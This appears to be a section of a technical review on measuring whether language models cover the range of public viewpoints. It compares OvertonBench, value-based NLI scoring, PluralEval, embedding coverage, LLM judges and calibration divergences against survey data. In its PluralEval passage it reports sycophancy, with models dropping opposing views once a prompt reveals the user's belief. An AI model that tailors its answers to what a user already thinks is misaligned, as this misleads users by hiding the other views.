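Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a view as covered if a majority of the people who hold it feel that the answer represents them, but they test this with the average rating, which can give a different result. If six people in a group of ten rate an answer 5 and the other four rate it 2, most of the group feel fully represented, but the average is 3.8 and the view counts as missing.

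The reverse is almost impossible. If "represented" means a rating of 4 or 5, a group can average 4 only if at least half its members give one of those ratings. The test is therefore stricter than the definition, so the published scores are probably lower than they would be if the test counted majorities.

The researchers checked other thresholds for the average, from 3.6 to 3.9. The top three models stayed the same, but the order below them was less stable. The typical correlation with the original ranking was 0.64 for the unweighted score, which corresponds to about five of the 28 pairs of models changing places. None of these checks replaced the average with a majority.

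A question about gun control shows that coverage can depend heavily on the threshold. The question was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, and the algorithm found six groups. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% accepted the need for regulation while affirming gun rights. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' example, an answer represents only these two groups, so its unweighted coverage is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage is 0.66.

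The actual answer from OpenAI's o4-mini got exactly those scores. The other seven models scored 0 on both versions because no group, including the one with most of the participants, gave any of their answers an average of 4. Yet at least one of those seven answers about gun control very likely mentioned stricter laws.

### The scores

The main results are adjusted scores, which come from a regression that allows for some questions being harder than others.

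| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| All eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |
| Covering one view per question | 0.169 | – |
| Covering only the largest group | – | 0.524 |

All the models scored higher than a hypothetical model that satisfied a single group on each question, and their average was more than twice its score. But the models' scores were close together. The lowest was 0.350, for Google's Gemma 3-27B, and this was the only unweighted score that differed from the average by more than chance could easily explain.

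In the pooled figure, a view is covered if at least one of the eight models satisfied the group that holds it. This corresponds to catalogue coverage, with models in place of lists. Although different models often give similar answers, a reader who consulted all eight would have found many more views here than in the best single answer. They would still have missed the views of almost a third of the groups. Some of the gain from pooling may be noise, because each group has eight chances to produce an average rating of 4, and one generous rating can be enough in a group of one or two people.

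### Large groups are hard to satisfy

In the weighted results, a model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.524. Seven of the eight models scored less than this, and DeepSeek V3 scored slightly more. Models therefore often fail to satisfy the people who hold the most common view.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may be noisier, because people who share a viewpoint don't all agree on whether an answer represents it. This disagreement would matter more in a large group because the threshold is fixed. A large group's average varies less by chance than a small group's, so if its expected average is slightly below the threshold, the group will rarely pass. For example, if every participant had an even chance of rating an answer 5 or 2, the expected average would be 3.5. A group with one member would pass half the time, but a group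 of 36, about the size of the one that wanted stricter gun laws, would need at least 24 ratings of 5, which would happen only about 3% of the time.

The ratings fit this explanation. Larger groups gave slightly higher average ratings than smaller ones (correlation 0.25), so models don't seem to serve common views worse than rare ones. Their answers may come close to satisfying a large group without counting as covering its view.

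### Very small groups

The unweighted score has the opposite problem, since it gives a group of one the same weight as a group of fifty. On the question about gay conversion therapy, the algorithm sorted about 60 people into 13 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet satisfied two of them, which together contained 82% of the participants, so its weighted coverage was 0.82. Its unweighted coverage was 0.15, because the other eleven groups counted equally despite having about eleven members between them.

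Support from one person in 60 is too little to make a view reasonable under Sorensen and colleagues' definition. The view might still have evidence in its favour, but OvertonBench doesn't check for that. Its unweighted score therefore penalizes models for leaving out some views that may not belong in the Overton window.

Weighting groups by size reduces this problem but lowers the penalty for ignoring minorities. The weighted and unweighted scores are most informative together. On the climate policy question, there were four groups, and o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each satisfied one, so both had an unweighted coverage of 0.25. The group that o4-mini satisfied favoured regulating carbon emissions and contained 80% of the participants, so its weighted coverage was 0.80. Llama 4 Maverick satisfied a group of about 5%, who wanted to balance regulation against the economy, so its weighted coverage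 was 0.05.

### Political and other questions

Which model comes first depends on the subject. The table gives adjusted scores for the 15 political questions and the 45 others.

| Model | Political, unweighted | Political, weighted | Other, unweighted | Other, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.540 | 0.395 | 0.468 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.249 | 0.433 | 0.504 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.289 | 0.397 | 0.433 | 0.560 |
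| Gemma 3-27B | 0.282 | 0.250 | 0.367 | 0.488 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.375 | 0.442 | 0.531 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.316 | 0.427 | 0.540 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.177 | 0.445 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.269 | 0.492 | 0.617 |

On political questions, o4-mini has the highest weighted and unweighted scores, and DeepSeek V3 has the lowest unweighted score. On the other questions, DeepSeek V3 ranks first, while o4-mini ranks second from last on the unweighted score and last on the weighted score. DeepSeek V3 also ranks first overall because three-quarters of the questions are not political. The overall ranking would therefore mislead a developer who wanted a model for discussing elections.

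Average unweighted coverage is about 0.28 on political questions and 0.43 on the others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues link this difference to the number of groups, which averaged 9.6 for political questions and 7.1 for the rest. The number of groups can't be the whole explanation, because its correlation with coverage across all 60 questions was only −0.17.

Some individual answers to political questions scored much higher than these averages. DeepSeek V3's answer to a question about Russia as an ally had the highest coverage, 0.75, satisfying six of eight groups. Satisfying every group, for the maximum score of 1.0, may be impossible on some divisive questions, because people with opposite opinions would have to feel mostly represented by the same text. If so, a score of 0.4 on those questions is closer to the best achievable score than it seems.

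### Newer models

Poole-Dayan and colleagues had people rate eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. In an appendix, they add three models from later in 2025, using a language model to predict the ratings participants would have given. On the political questions, Grok-4 scored 0.348 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.327, both slightly below o4-mini at 0.362. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of all eleven, so newer models were not consistently better.

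*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) reports more recent coverage scores for GPT-5.4 on an adjusted version of OvertonBench. The model was explicitly told to give several perspectives, and another language model judged its answers. It scored 0.376 on the political questions, 0.462 on the others and 0.441 overall. The overall score is a little higher than DeepSeek V3's 0.417 from human raters, but the instruction and the change of judge could easily account for the difference.

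## Can viewpoints be found and judged in free text without asking people?

Model answers don't come with viewpoint labels the way films come with genre labels, so OvertonBench had people supply the viewpoints and judge whether answers represented them. This took almost 29,000 ratings for eight models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe repeated studies of this size as costly and slow. A developer who wants to compare dozens of versions of a model needs a faster method.

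Some researchers check answers against an existing list of values. Others build the list from online discussions, and still others use no list and compare model texts directly with human texts.

### Checking an answer against a list of values

One text entails another if a person who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. "The council closed the road to cars" entails "Cars can't use the road". Natural language inference (NLI) models are trained to predict this for any pair of texts, and running them takes little compute.

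*Modular Pluralism* (2024) uses an NLI model to score Overton pluralism. The test questions come from Value Kaleidoscope, a collection that pairs situations, such as taking down the website 4chan, with the values that bear on them. The NLI model checks an answer for each listed value, and the score is the percentage it finds, so it measures coverage of values rather than viewpoints. *VITAL* (2025) applies the method to health, with 1,649 situations and an average of about seven options for each. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) and *VISPA* (2026) calculate coverage with the same NLI model as *Modular Pluralism*.

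An answer can mention many values without covering many viewpoints, because the same value can support opposing views. In the smartphone example, concern for pupils' safety can support a ban, because phones make bullying easier, or count against one, because pupils may need to call for help. An answer that argued only for the whole-day ban could get a high score by mentioning safety, learning, fairness and mental health. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also object that the list of values is fixed in advance and not grounded in data from people, so covering it doesn't amount to covering the Overton window.

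NLI models also have trouble with the kind of text that chatbots write. Poole-Dayan and colleagues planned to use entailment for OvertonBench, but abandoned it after trying to reproduce earlier results, because the method failed on longer texts and on sentences with several claims. "A ban would reduce distraction, but schools differ and head teachers know their pupils best" contains three claims. They considered having a language model split every sentence into single claims first, but decided to ask people instead.

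*Modular Pluralism* does compare its results with human judgement. In its method, six small models, each trained on news or social media with a particular political leaning, comment on a question, and a larger model then summarizes the comments. This raised value coverage by 28% and 50% over the strongest alternative for the two main models tested. Five people and GPT-4 also compared pairs of answers, and both preferred the method's answers as more pluralistic. But simply telling a model to reflect diverse values, which brought no consistent improvement in the NLI score, was the strongest competitor in these comparisons. The comparisons also don't measure how much of the range of views either answer covers.

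### Building the list from a crowd

PluralEval takes its viewpoints from what people have written. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues introduce it together with WildSCOPE, a collection of about 1,200 discussion threads from three Reddit communities. Two of the communities discuss economics and politics. In the third, people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The test has four steps:

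1. Split the comments in a thread into atomic opinions, each making a single point.
2. Group the opinions that make the same point, and summarize each group.
3. Ask the model under test for several plausible opinions on the question, for example ten, in one response.
4. Have an LLM judge decide which of the crowd's opinions the response contains.

The researchers then calculate recall and precision, the equivalents of coverage and validity. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* also extracts perspectives from human text, using book reviews.

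Both scores depend on which opinions people expressed in the thread, so a model's precision falls if it offers a defensible opinion that nobody there expressed. One of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform.

Asking for a list of opinions also affects what the test measures. Model 2 might name all five views on smartphones when someone asks for ten opinions, but argue for only one in its ordinary answers. PluralEval would still give it a high score for knowing the views. Mundada and colleagues say their test simulates a user who deliberately asks for a range of opinions, and they leave ordinary single answers to future work.

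The main finding is that coverage falls when the prompt reveals what the user believes, mainly because the model leaves out opposing views. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The stated belief acts somewhat like a user's history in a recommender, shifting the views shown towards what the person already thinks. In a related test, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions from a thread. Its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a belief, although this measures knowledge of popularity, not coverage. Tests that use only neutral questions, such as OvertonBench, may therefore overestimate how many views people see when they mention their own opinion.

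All of this depends on the LLM judge. Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of its decisions, and the judge agreed with them 80% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the judge was too lenient and matched opinions that were on the same topic but subtly different. If the judge had matched half of the 100 pairs, and leniency explained every disagreement, then 20 of its 50 matches would be wrong.

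Mundada and colleagues argue that the judge's leniency doesn't affect comparisons between models, because it applies to all of them. That holds only if the models write in similar ways. A vague response touches on many opinions without stating any, so a lenient judge is more likely to find false matches in it than in a precise response. Nobody has yet tested whether people perceive responses with higher PluralEval scores as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues note that this would be difficult, since the raters would need to know all the crowd's viewpoints.

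### Comparing texts without categories

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, published in August 2026, Yang, Wenger and So avoid categories altogether. They collect human texts written for a task, convert them to embeddings, and draw a neighbourhood of the same radius around each one. A human text counts as covered if at least one model text falls inside its neighbourhood. They call the resulting score LLM Coverage, or LLM-Cov:

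LLM-Cov = human texts with a model text within the radius ÷ all human texts

The In-Boundary Rate, or IBR, reverses the comparison and plays the part of validity:

IBR = model texts with a human text within the radius ÷ all model texts

Their example is a list of uses for a rope. People suggest "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". The model suggests lassoing cattle, creating a swing and using it as a lash. The model's lasso suggestion covers both human lasso suggestions and its swing covers the human swing, but nothing it suggests is close to the belt, so LLM-Cov is 3/4. No human suggestion is close to the lash, so the IBR is 2/3.

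Yang and colleagues set the radius to the median distance between a human text and its 15th-nearest neighbour among those texts. They also measure how well a second, equally large set of human texts covers the first. That coverage is a realistic target, because even people doing the same task don't reproduce everything others have written.

The study tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three tasks: suggesting uses for a rope, naming ten words as unrelated as possible, and writing short Harry Potter fan fiction. It ran each model at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0.

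| Task | Measure | Models at 0.3 | Models at 1.0 | Second human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | LLM-Cov | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| | IBR | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated words | LLM-Cov | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| | IBR | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Fan fiction | LLM-Cov | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| | IBR | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Averaged over both temperatures, the models covered between 35% and 47% of the human texts, depending on the task. They fell furthest behind on unusual human texts, those far from the centre of the distribution. When the output of several models was pooled, each added model increased coverage by less than the one before, and the pool never reached the coverage of the human sample.

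Raising the temperature increased coverage but pushed some model texts outside the human neighbourhoods. Yang and colleagues call these texts arguably less useful. However, the second human sample had a lower IBR than the models, even at the higher temperature. An IBR near 1 may therefore mean that a model keeps to the most typical responses, and a modest fall is not evidence that its answers have become worse.

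The scores depend on the radius. With a smaller radius, based on the 25th percentile of the distances instead of the median, the models reached 21% of human coverage on the rope task. At the 75th percentile, they reached 60%. The models covered less than the human sample at every setting, so that finding is more reliable than the size of the gap.

Two people and two LLM judges examined 600 pairs of texts to check whether texts close together in the embedding space were similar. For the rope, they rated 77% of the covered pairs clearly similar, compared with 23% of the uncovered pairs. The match was looser for fan fiction, where 52% of the covered pairs had clearly similar themes but only 32% had clearly similar events. The fan fiction comparison is also weaker because the human texts were excerpts from stories published online, while the models wrote complete stories on request, so some of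 the gap may come from the difference in assignment.

None of the three tasks involves a contested question. Embeddings can place opposed stances close together, so a human text against a smartphone ban might count as covered by a model's argument for the ban. The method would then show good coverage for a model that expressed only one side. Yang and colleagues suggest extending the method to free-text survey answers by first extracting themes from the embeddings. This would require repeating the audit on pairs of texts that disagree.

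Even without categories, we still have to choose whether to count people or ideas. "Lasso cattle" and "Lasso cows and steer" are practically the same suggestion, and merging them lowers coverage in the rope example from 3/4 to 2/3. LLM-Cov counts every human text separately, so an idea counts for more if many people had it, much as in weighted coverage.

### Where does one viewpoint end and another begin?

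*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that finding and judging viewpoints in free text is hard even for people. The researchers took 762 arguments on 100 topics from Kialo, a website that organizes debates into short points for and against, and had GPT-4o rewrite each argument five times in the style of a Reddit comment. They knew which argument each passage came from, so they could check whether people and 12 models recognized it. The table shows the best model for each measure, which is not always the same.

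| Measure | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the exact number of opinions in a text | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| Average error in that number | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Matched a passage to the right argument | 85.4% | 90.6% |
| Matched it to an argument on the right side | 95.0% | 94.3% |
| Identified the majority side of a mixed text | 76.4% | 85.6% |

The models were from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Yet people counted correctly less than half the time and were off by about one opinion on average. Some of the difficulty is therefore in the task itself, because the "correct" number depends on how Kialo's users separated one argument from another. Both people and models were much better at recognizing which side a passage supported. When a model matched a passage to the wrong argument, it often chose a similar one on the same side, such as "Trophy hunting benefits local communities"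 instead of "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts".

In the 47 texts where every model miscounted the opinions, 71.5% of the answers were too high and 24.6% were too low. Nie and colleagues give an example with eight passages on schools and mental health that express only four opinions. Four passages say that schools harm pupils by demanding conformity, two say that schools can spot children in distress, one blames the workload, and one blames bullying.

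The difference can reverse a comparison between two answers. Suppose Answer X mentions only conformity and Answer Y mentions workload and bullying. Their coverage depends on how finely the tester divides the passages:

| What counts as a viewpoint | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight passages | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Each of the four opinions | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Each of two sides: schools harm or help | 0.50 | 0.50 |

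Splitting favours X because four passages repeat its one point. If each passage came from a different person, the scores in the first row would equal the weighted coverage of the four opinions. A judge that fails to merge duplicates can therefore turn an unweighted score into a weighted one without the tester noticing. Reporting both scores helps, because splitting a view in two doesn't change weighted coverage as long as the answer covers both halves or neither.

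Clustering people by their votes, as OvertonBench does, leaves the same problem, because the score depends on how finely people are grouped. Its algorithm found three groups on the question about trans rights and 19 on the firing of government workers, so an answer that satisfies one group scores 0.33 on the first question and 0.05 on the second. Poole-Dayan and colleagues wanted groups fine enough to capture real minority views, but not so fine that a majority view would split into many groups and dominate the score. But the best grouping by a statistical criterion needn't be the one participants would choose.

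Concessions cause a different kind of error. In the last task in the PERSPECTRA table, every model failed on the same 34 texts. In 20 of these, passages conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other, such as by acknowledging the health risks of cannabis and then calling for legalization. Chatbots often write this way. A judge given "A ban has some appeal, but schools should decide for themselves" has to classify the sentence as supporting the second position, then apply the tester's rule on whether half a sentence is enough to count the first as covered.

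### Can a model predict how people would rate an answer?

OvertonBench avoids some of these problems because its LLM judge predicts how well a particular participant would feel represented, rather than looking for viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view on a question and the participant's ratings of seven of the eight answers. The judge then predicted the rating of the eighth on the same scale from 1 to 5. Because of the cost, they did this only for the 15 political questions.

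| Method of prediction | Average error, in points | Rank correlation with the real ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Average of the person's other seven ratings | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Rating the person gave to the most similar answer | 0.72 | 0.59 |

The judge is only 0.04 points more accurate than simple averaging. The average reflects whether someone rates generously or harshly on a question, without using the answer's text. Much of the judge's accuracy could come from the same information. To compare models, the judge must also detect what makes one answer more representative than another, and its small lead over averaging is weak evidence that it can.

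In a pilot study, the judge was much less accurate without the other ratings. On a sample of 250 ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 0.64 when it received both the other ratings and the person's written view. The error rose to 1.05 with the written view alone, and to 1.38 with only the person's age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. The method can therefore estimate how existing participants would rate a new model's answer to an old question. For a new question, someone would first have to recruit participants and collect ratings, or accept a much larger error.

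The task is also hard for people. One of the researchers tried to predict 300 of the pilot ratings and did worse than the judge. In the main study, the judge's errors differed slightly by political party but not detectably by sex or ethnicity.

### Does the judge rank models correctly?

Developers need to know which model represents more people. On this question, Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a much stronger result, a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human scores and the judge's. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. To get this figure, the researchers replaced the human ratings of one model with predictions, kept the human ratings of the other seven, and recalculated the ranking. They did this for each model in turn and averaged the correlations.

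The paper also gives the judge's score for each model, so anyone can compare the two complete rankings:

| Model | Score from people | Rank | Score from judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 1 | 0.299 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 2 | 0.262 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.289 | 3 | 0.226 | 6 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.282 | 4 | 0.292 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 5 | 0.197 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 6 | 0.254 | 5 |
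| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 7 | 0.329 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 8 | 0.224 | 7 |

If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The squared rank differences add up to 62, of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributes 36 by moving from seventh place to first. The correlation is therefore 1 − 372 ÷ 504, or 0.26. This figure was calculated from the published scores, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues do not report it. For the seven models other than Claude, the correlation is 0.68.

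Replacing one score at a time in the same table also reproduces the reported figure, with an average correlation between 0.88 and 0.90 depending on how a tie is broken. The two results differ so much because, in the one-at-a-time test, seven of the eight scores are identical in both rankings. Even a judge that put the replaced model in a random position would average 0.84. The test resembles one realistic use, adding a single new model to a group that people have already rated, but a correlation of 0.88 is hardly better than chance there.

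The judge's errors don't fully explain the low correlation for the complete rankings. The human scores are close together, and on these questions only o4-mini and DeepSeek V3 differed from the average by more than chance could easily explain. A second group of participants might well put the models in the middle in a different order. The correlation of 0.26 is also a rough estimate because it is based on only eight models. The error for Claude is harder to explain this way, because the judge overestimated its score by 0.10 and the human scores span only 0.14.

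Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge as a first filter and having people rate the finalists. An appendix compares the judge's shortlists with the models that people ranked highest. A shortlist of two would include one of people's top two, a shortlist of four would include three of their top four, and a shortlist of six would include five of their top six. Random selection would include 0.5, 2 and 4.5 of them on average. A developer who used the judge to shortlist four models would therefore do better than chance, but one who used it to pick a winner would have chosen Claude, which people ranked second from last.

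The predicted scores for the three newer models need similar caution. The ranking that includes them seems to combine human scores for the original eight models with predicted scores for the new ones, because the original eight all score exactly 0.004 higher than their human scores. In that ranking, o4-mini is slightly ahead of Grok-4 and GPT-5.1. But the judge gave o4-mini only 0.299, less than it gave either of them, so both would probably have ranked above o4-mini if the ranking had used the judge's scores for every model. Developers should compare predicted scores only with other predicted scores, and even then the judge may overrate one model, as it did with Claude.

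## Can calibration measure whether answers match the spread of public opinion?

Calibration depends on how often a view appears, not just whether it appears, which is all that coverage measures. Recommender researchers have formulas for comparing two distributions, and several teams have made similar comparisons between language models' answers and opinion survey results.

### From film history to public opinion

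Steck (2018), a researcher at Netflix, proposed calibration because systems optimized for accuracy tend to drop a user's lesser interests. Suppose a system's only data about a user is that they have watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. Recommending only romance should match the genre of the user's next film 70% of the time. The match rate falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% if the system recommends both genres in the user's proportions, so the most accurate list has no action films.

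Weighted coverage per answer creates the same incentive for a model that gives one view per answer, since Model 2 would score higher if it always argued for the whole-day ban.

Steck compares two distributions over genres. The target p comes from the films the user has watched, and q comes from the recommended list, where higher-ranked films can count for more. The gap between them is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, given here in bits:

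KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the shares match, and it has no upper limit. Steck chose it partly because it is sensitive to errors on small shares. With only two genres, recommending a genre 1% of the time when the user watches it 2% of the time gives a divergence about 20 times as large as recommending it 49% of the time when the user watches it 50% of the time.

The formula works with any target, but the choice of target can reverse the result. The table gives total variation distances for someone who has only ever supported the whole-day ban, and for the population in the smartphone example:

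| | Target: this person's own views | Target: the population |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| A model that always argues for the ban | 0 | 0.60 |

The first target rewards the kind of sycophancy that the PluralEval researchers found, while the second rewards distributional pluralism.

For users with a narrow history, Steck also describes mixing their own shares with the average over all users. With equal weights, the target for the ban's supporter would be 70% for the ban, 15% for a lessons-only ban and 15% for the other three views together. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe a similar method that combines each user's own target with one that experts set for the whole system. Both methods broaden what the person sees, but neither matches the population's shares.

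### Measuring the gap

Model 2 matches the population on three of the five views. It argues for C (let each school decide) in 20% of its answers, while 15% of people support that view, and it never argues for E (no restrictions), which 5% of people support. Its total variation distance from the population is half of 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.05.

Its KL divergence is infinite, because the formula divides E's share of the population by zero. Steck avoids this by mixing a little of the target into q before comparing them:

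q̃ᵢ = (1 − α) qᵢ + α pᵢ

Steck used a smoothing weight of α = 0.01, which gives E a share of 0.05% instead of zero and makes the divergence 0.27 bits. With α = 0.1, the divergence would be 0.11 bits. The answers are the same in both cases, so two testers who don't state their smoothing weights can publish very different scores for one model without readers knowing why.

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence doesn't need smoothing. It compares each distribution with m, the midpoint between them, and averages the two results:

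JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The result is always finite because a view can have a share of zero at the midpoint only if it is missing from both distributions. With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0 to 1, and Model 2 scores 0.028. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state whether they report the divergence or its square root, which is 0.17 for Model 2. Another option is the Hellinger distance, which Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2022) use as an alternative to KL divergence in *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations*. It is also always finite, and Model 2 scores 0.16.

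The measures differ in how heavily they penalize a missing view. Suppose that Model 2 replaced one of its two arguments for C with an argument for E:

| Measure | Model 2 (C twice, E never) | Changed version (C once, E once) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| JS divergence | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| KL divergence, α = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| KL divergence, α = 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
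| KL divergence, no smoothing | infinite | 0.04 |

Total variation distance doesn't distinguish the two versions. KL divergence with light smoothing separates them most clearly, but E accounts for nearly all the difference, and only one answer in ten has changed.

### How much of the gap is chance?

Steck mentions statistical tests that allow for short lists but suggests ignoring the effect of list length, partly because exact tests can take too much computation. Someone testing a language model can't safely ignore it. Suppose a model chose each answer at random in exactly the population's proportions. Ten of its answers would still rarely match those proportions closely. With k views and n answers, the average JS divergence would be approximately:

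(k − 1) ÷ (8 n ln 2)

This is the noise floor, the score that a perfectly calibrated model would get on average by chance. The formula comes from treating the divergence as a sum of squared errors, each divided by the view's share, which averages (k − 1) ÷ n. The 8 comes from the definition of JS divergence, and ln 2 converts the result to bits.

For five views and ten answers, the formula gives 0.07. It is inaccurate for samples this small, because a view such as E would appear only once in every two samples on average. The exact average over all possible samples is 0.09. Model 2's score of 0.028 is well below both figures, so its answers fit the population more closely than a perfectly calibrated model's usually would. The ten answers therefore provide no evidence that Model 2 is miscalibrated, even though it never argued for E, but they are too few to show that it is well calibrated. With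 100 answers, the floor falls to about 0.007.

Survey shares are also estimates, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, and errors in them raise the floor. Shares from 60 respondents would add about 0.012 to it, while shares from 1,000 would add less than 0.001. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) simulates only about 100 respondents per question but keeps this error small by taking the human shares from the full survey.

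In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) measured a noise floor by drawing 30 answers at random from the human distribution for each survey question and comparing them with that distribution. The average total variation distance was 0.115. A model that scored 0.15 with 30 answers per question would therefore be close to the best score it could expect.

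### What a low divergence can hide

A view that a model never expresses adds half its share of the population to the JS divergence. View E has a share of 0.05, so its absence accounts for 0.025 of Model 2's divergence of 0.028. Omitting a view held by 2% of people would add only 0.01, less than the noise floor for 50 answers.

Leaving a rare view out of a small sample can improve the calibration score. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe the same problem in film lists, where adding one film from a rarely watched genre can immediately make the list less calibrated. If 2% of people hold a view and one of ten answers expresses it, the view gets five times its share. It then adds 0.021 to the JS divergence, about twice as much as if the model had left it out.

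Wu and Bodhwani give an example with three possible answers, chosen by 70, 20 and 10% of a group. A system that predicts 70, 30 and 0% has a total variation distance of only 0.1 from the group's answers, but it omits the answer that one person in ten gave. A prediction of 60, 30 and 10% would have the same distance and include all three answers. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting both the overall distance and how a system treats uncommon answers.

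### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

Most tests of distributional pluralism use multiple-choice surveys, because the share of people who chose each answer is already known. The best-known question sets, both from 2023, are OpinionQA, which uses Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, and GlobalOpinionQA, which uses the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. Later studies still take questions from both, but obtain the model's distribution of answers differently.

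Early studies used the probability a language model gives to each answer option. A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If a question has options A to D, the tester can read off the probability of each letter. The tester can also sample many answers from the model and count how often it picks each option, or ask the model to state the percentages itself, for example "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%".

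Meister and colleagues first compared these methods on a biased coin. They told the model how often the coin should land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probability it gave to the heads token was often far from the figure in the prompt. When the model wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages, the results were much closer to that figure.

They then asked models to represent groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey about which books people would like to read. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers:

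| Model | Option probabilities | 30 answers in one sequence | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

Assuming that every option was equally popular gave a distance of 0.363, so the option probabilities were worse than having no information. Their main fault was putting too much weight on one or two options. When Meister and colleagues flattened GPT-4's probabilities with a standard correction, its distance fell to 0.273, but the same correction barely helped Llama 3. Stated percentages did best for every model, although some of their advantage over the sequences may come from sampling noise, which stated percentages avoid.

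More recent work has found the same concentration when models answer in separate calls. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) set a target of 70% for one option and 30% for another, and all 200 answers were the first option. It also asked a model to imitate people based on descriptions of them, and repeated each OpinionQA question 50 times per description. In 57 of 100 combinations of description and question, all 50 answers were identical. This is not necessarily a fault, since a real person would probably also give the same answer each time, but it is one if the description is general enough to fit people who disagree.

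One likely reason a sequence does better than separate calls is that the model can take into account the answers it has already written. In separate calls, it tends to give its best guess every time. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found a JS divergence of over 0.6 between a model's repeated single choices and the percentages the same model stated, though the questions were about travel destinations, not opinions.

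Researchers who want to predict survey results have good reason to prefer stated percentages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses them because earlier work found them more accurate, and *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that, for general-purpose models, they were usually closer to human data than sampled answers were. Models that did well with one method also tended to do well with the other. The main exceptions were models built to imitate human behaviour, such as Centaur-70B, which came second on sampled answers and last on stated percentages.

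Stated percentages test what a model knows about public opinion, but distributional pluralism is about the answers it gives. A model that always argued for the whole-day ban could get a perfect score by stating the survey results correctly. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) makes the same distinction. It describes option probabilities as faithful to the model's behaviour but too concentrated, and stated percentages as closer to the shape of a group's opinion but not necessarily faithful to the model's behaviour. A tester has to sample answers to find out which views users will read.

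Models sometimes refuse to answer, which complicates sampling. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) leaves invalid responses out of its formula. If a model declined to answer eight times out of ten, its shares would come from the other two answers, and the score would not show how rarely it had expressed a view.

### How well do models match surveys?

In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 92 questions about health, politics and values. Their score, opinion alignment, accounts for the order of the answer options. If people trust vaccines "a lot", a model's score drops less if it answers "somewhat" than if it answers "not at all". A score of 100% is a perfect match.

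For the five main models, stated percentages scored 80.1% on average and sampled answers scored 64.0%. Some of the difference is probably noise, because the researchers sampled only five answers per question, so each share could change only in steps of 20 percentage points. Telling the models which group to represent raised the average for stated percentages slightly, to 81.1%, and left the average for sampled answers at 64.0%.

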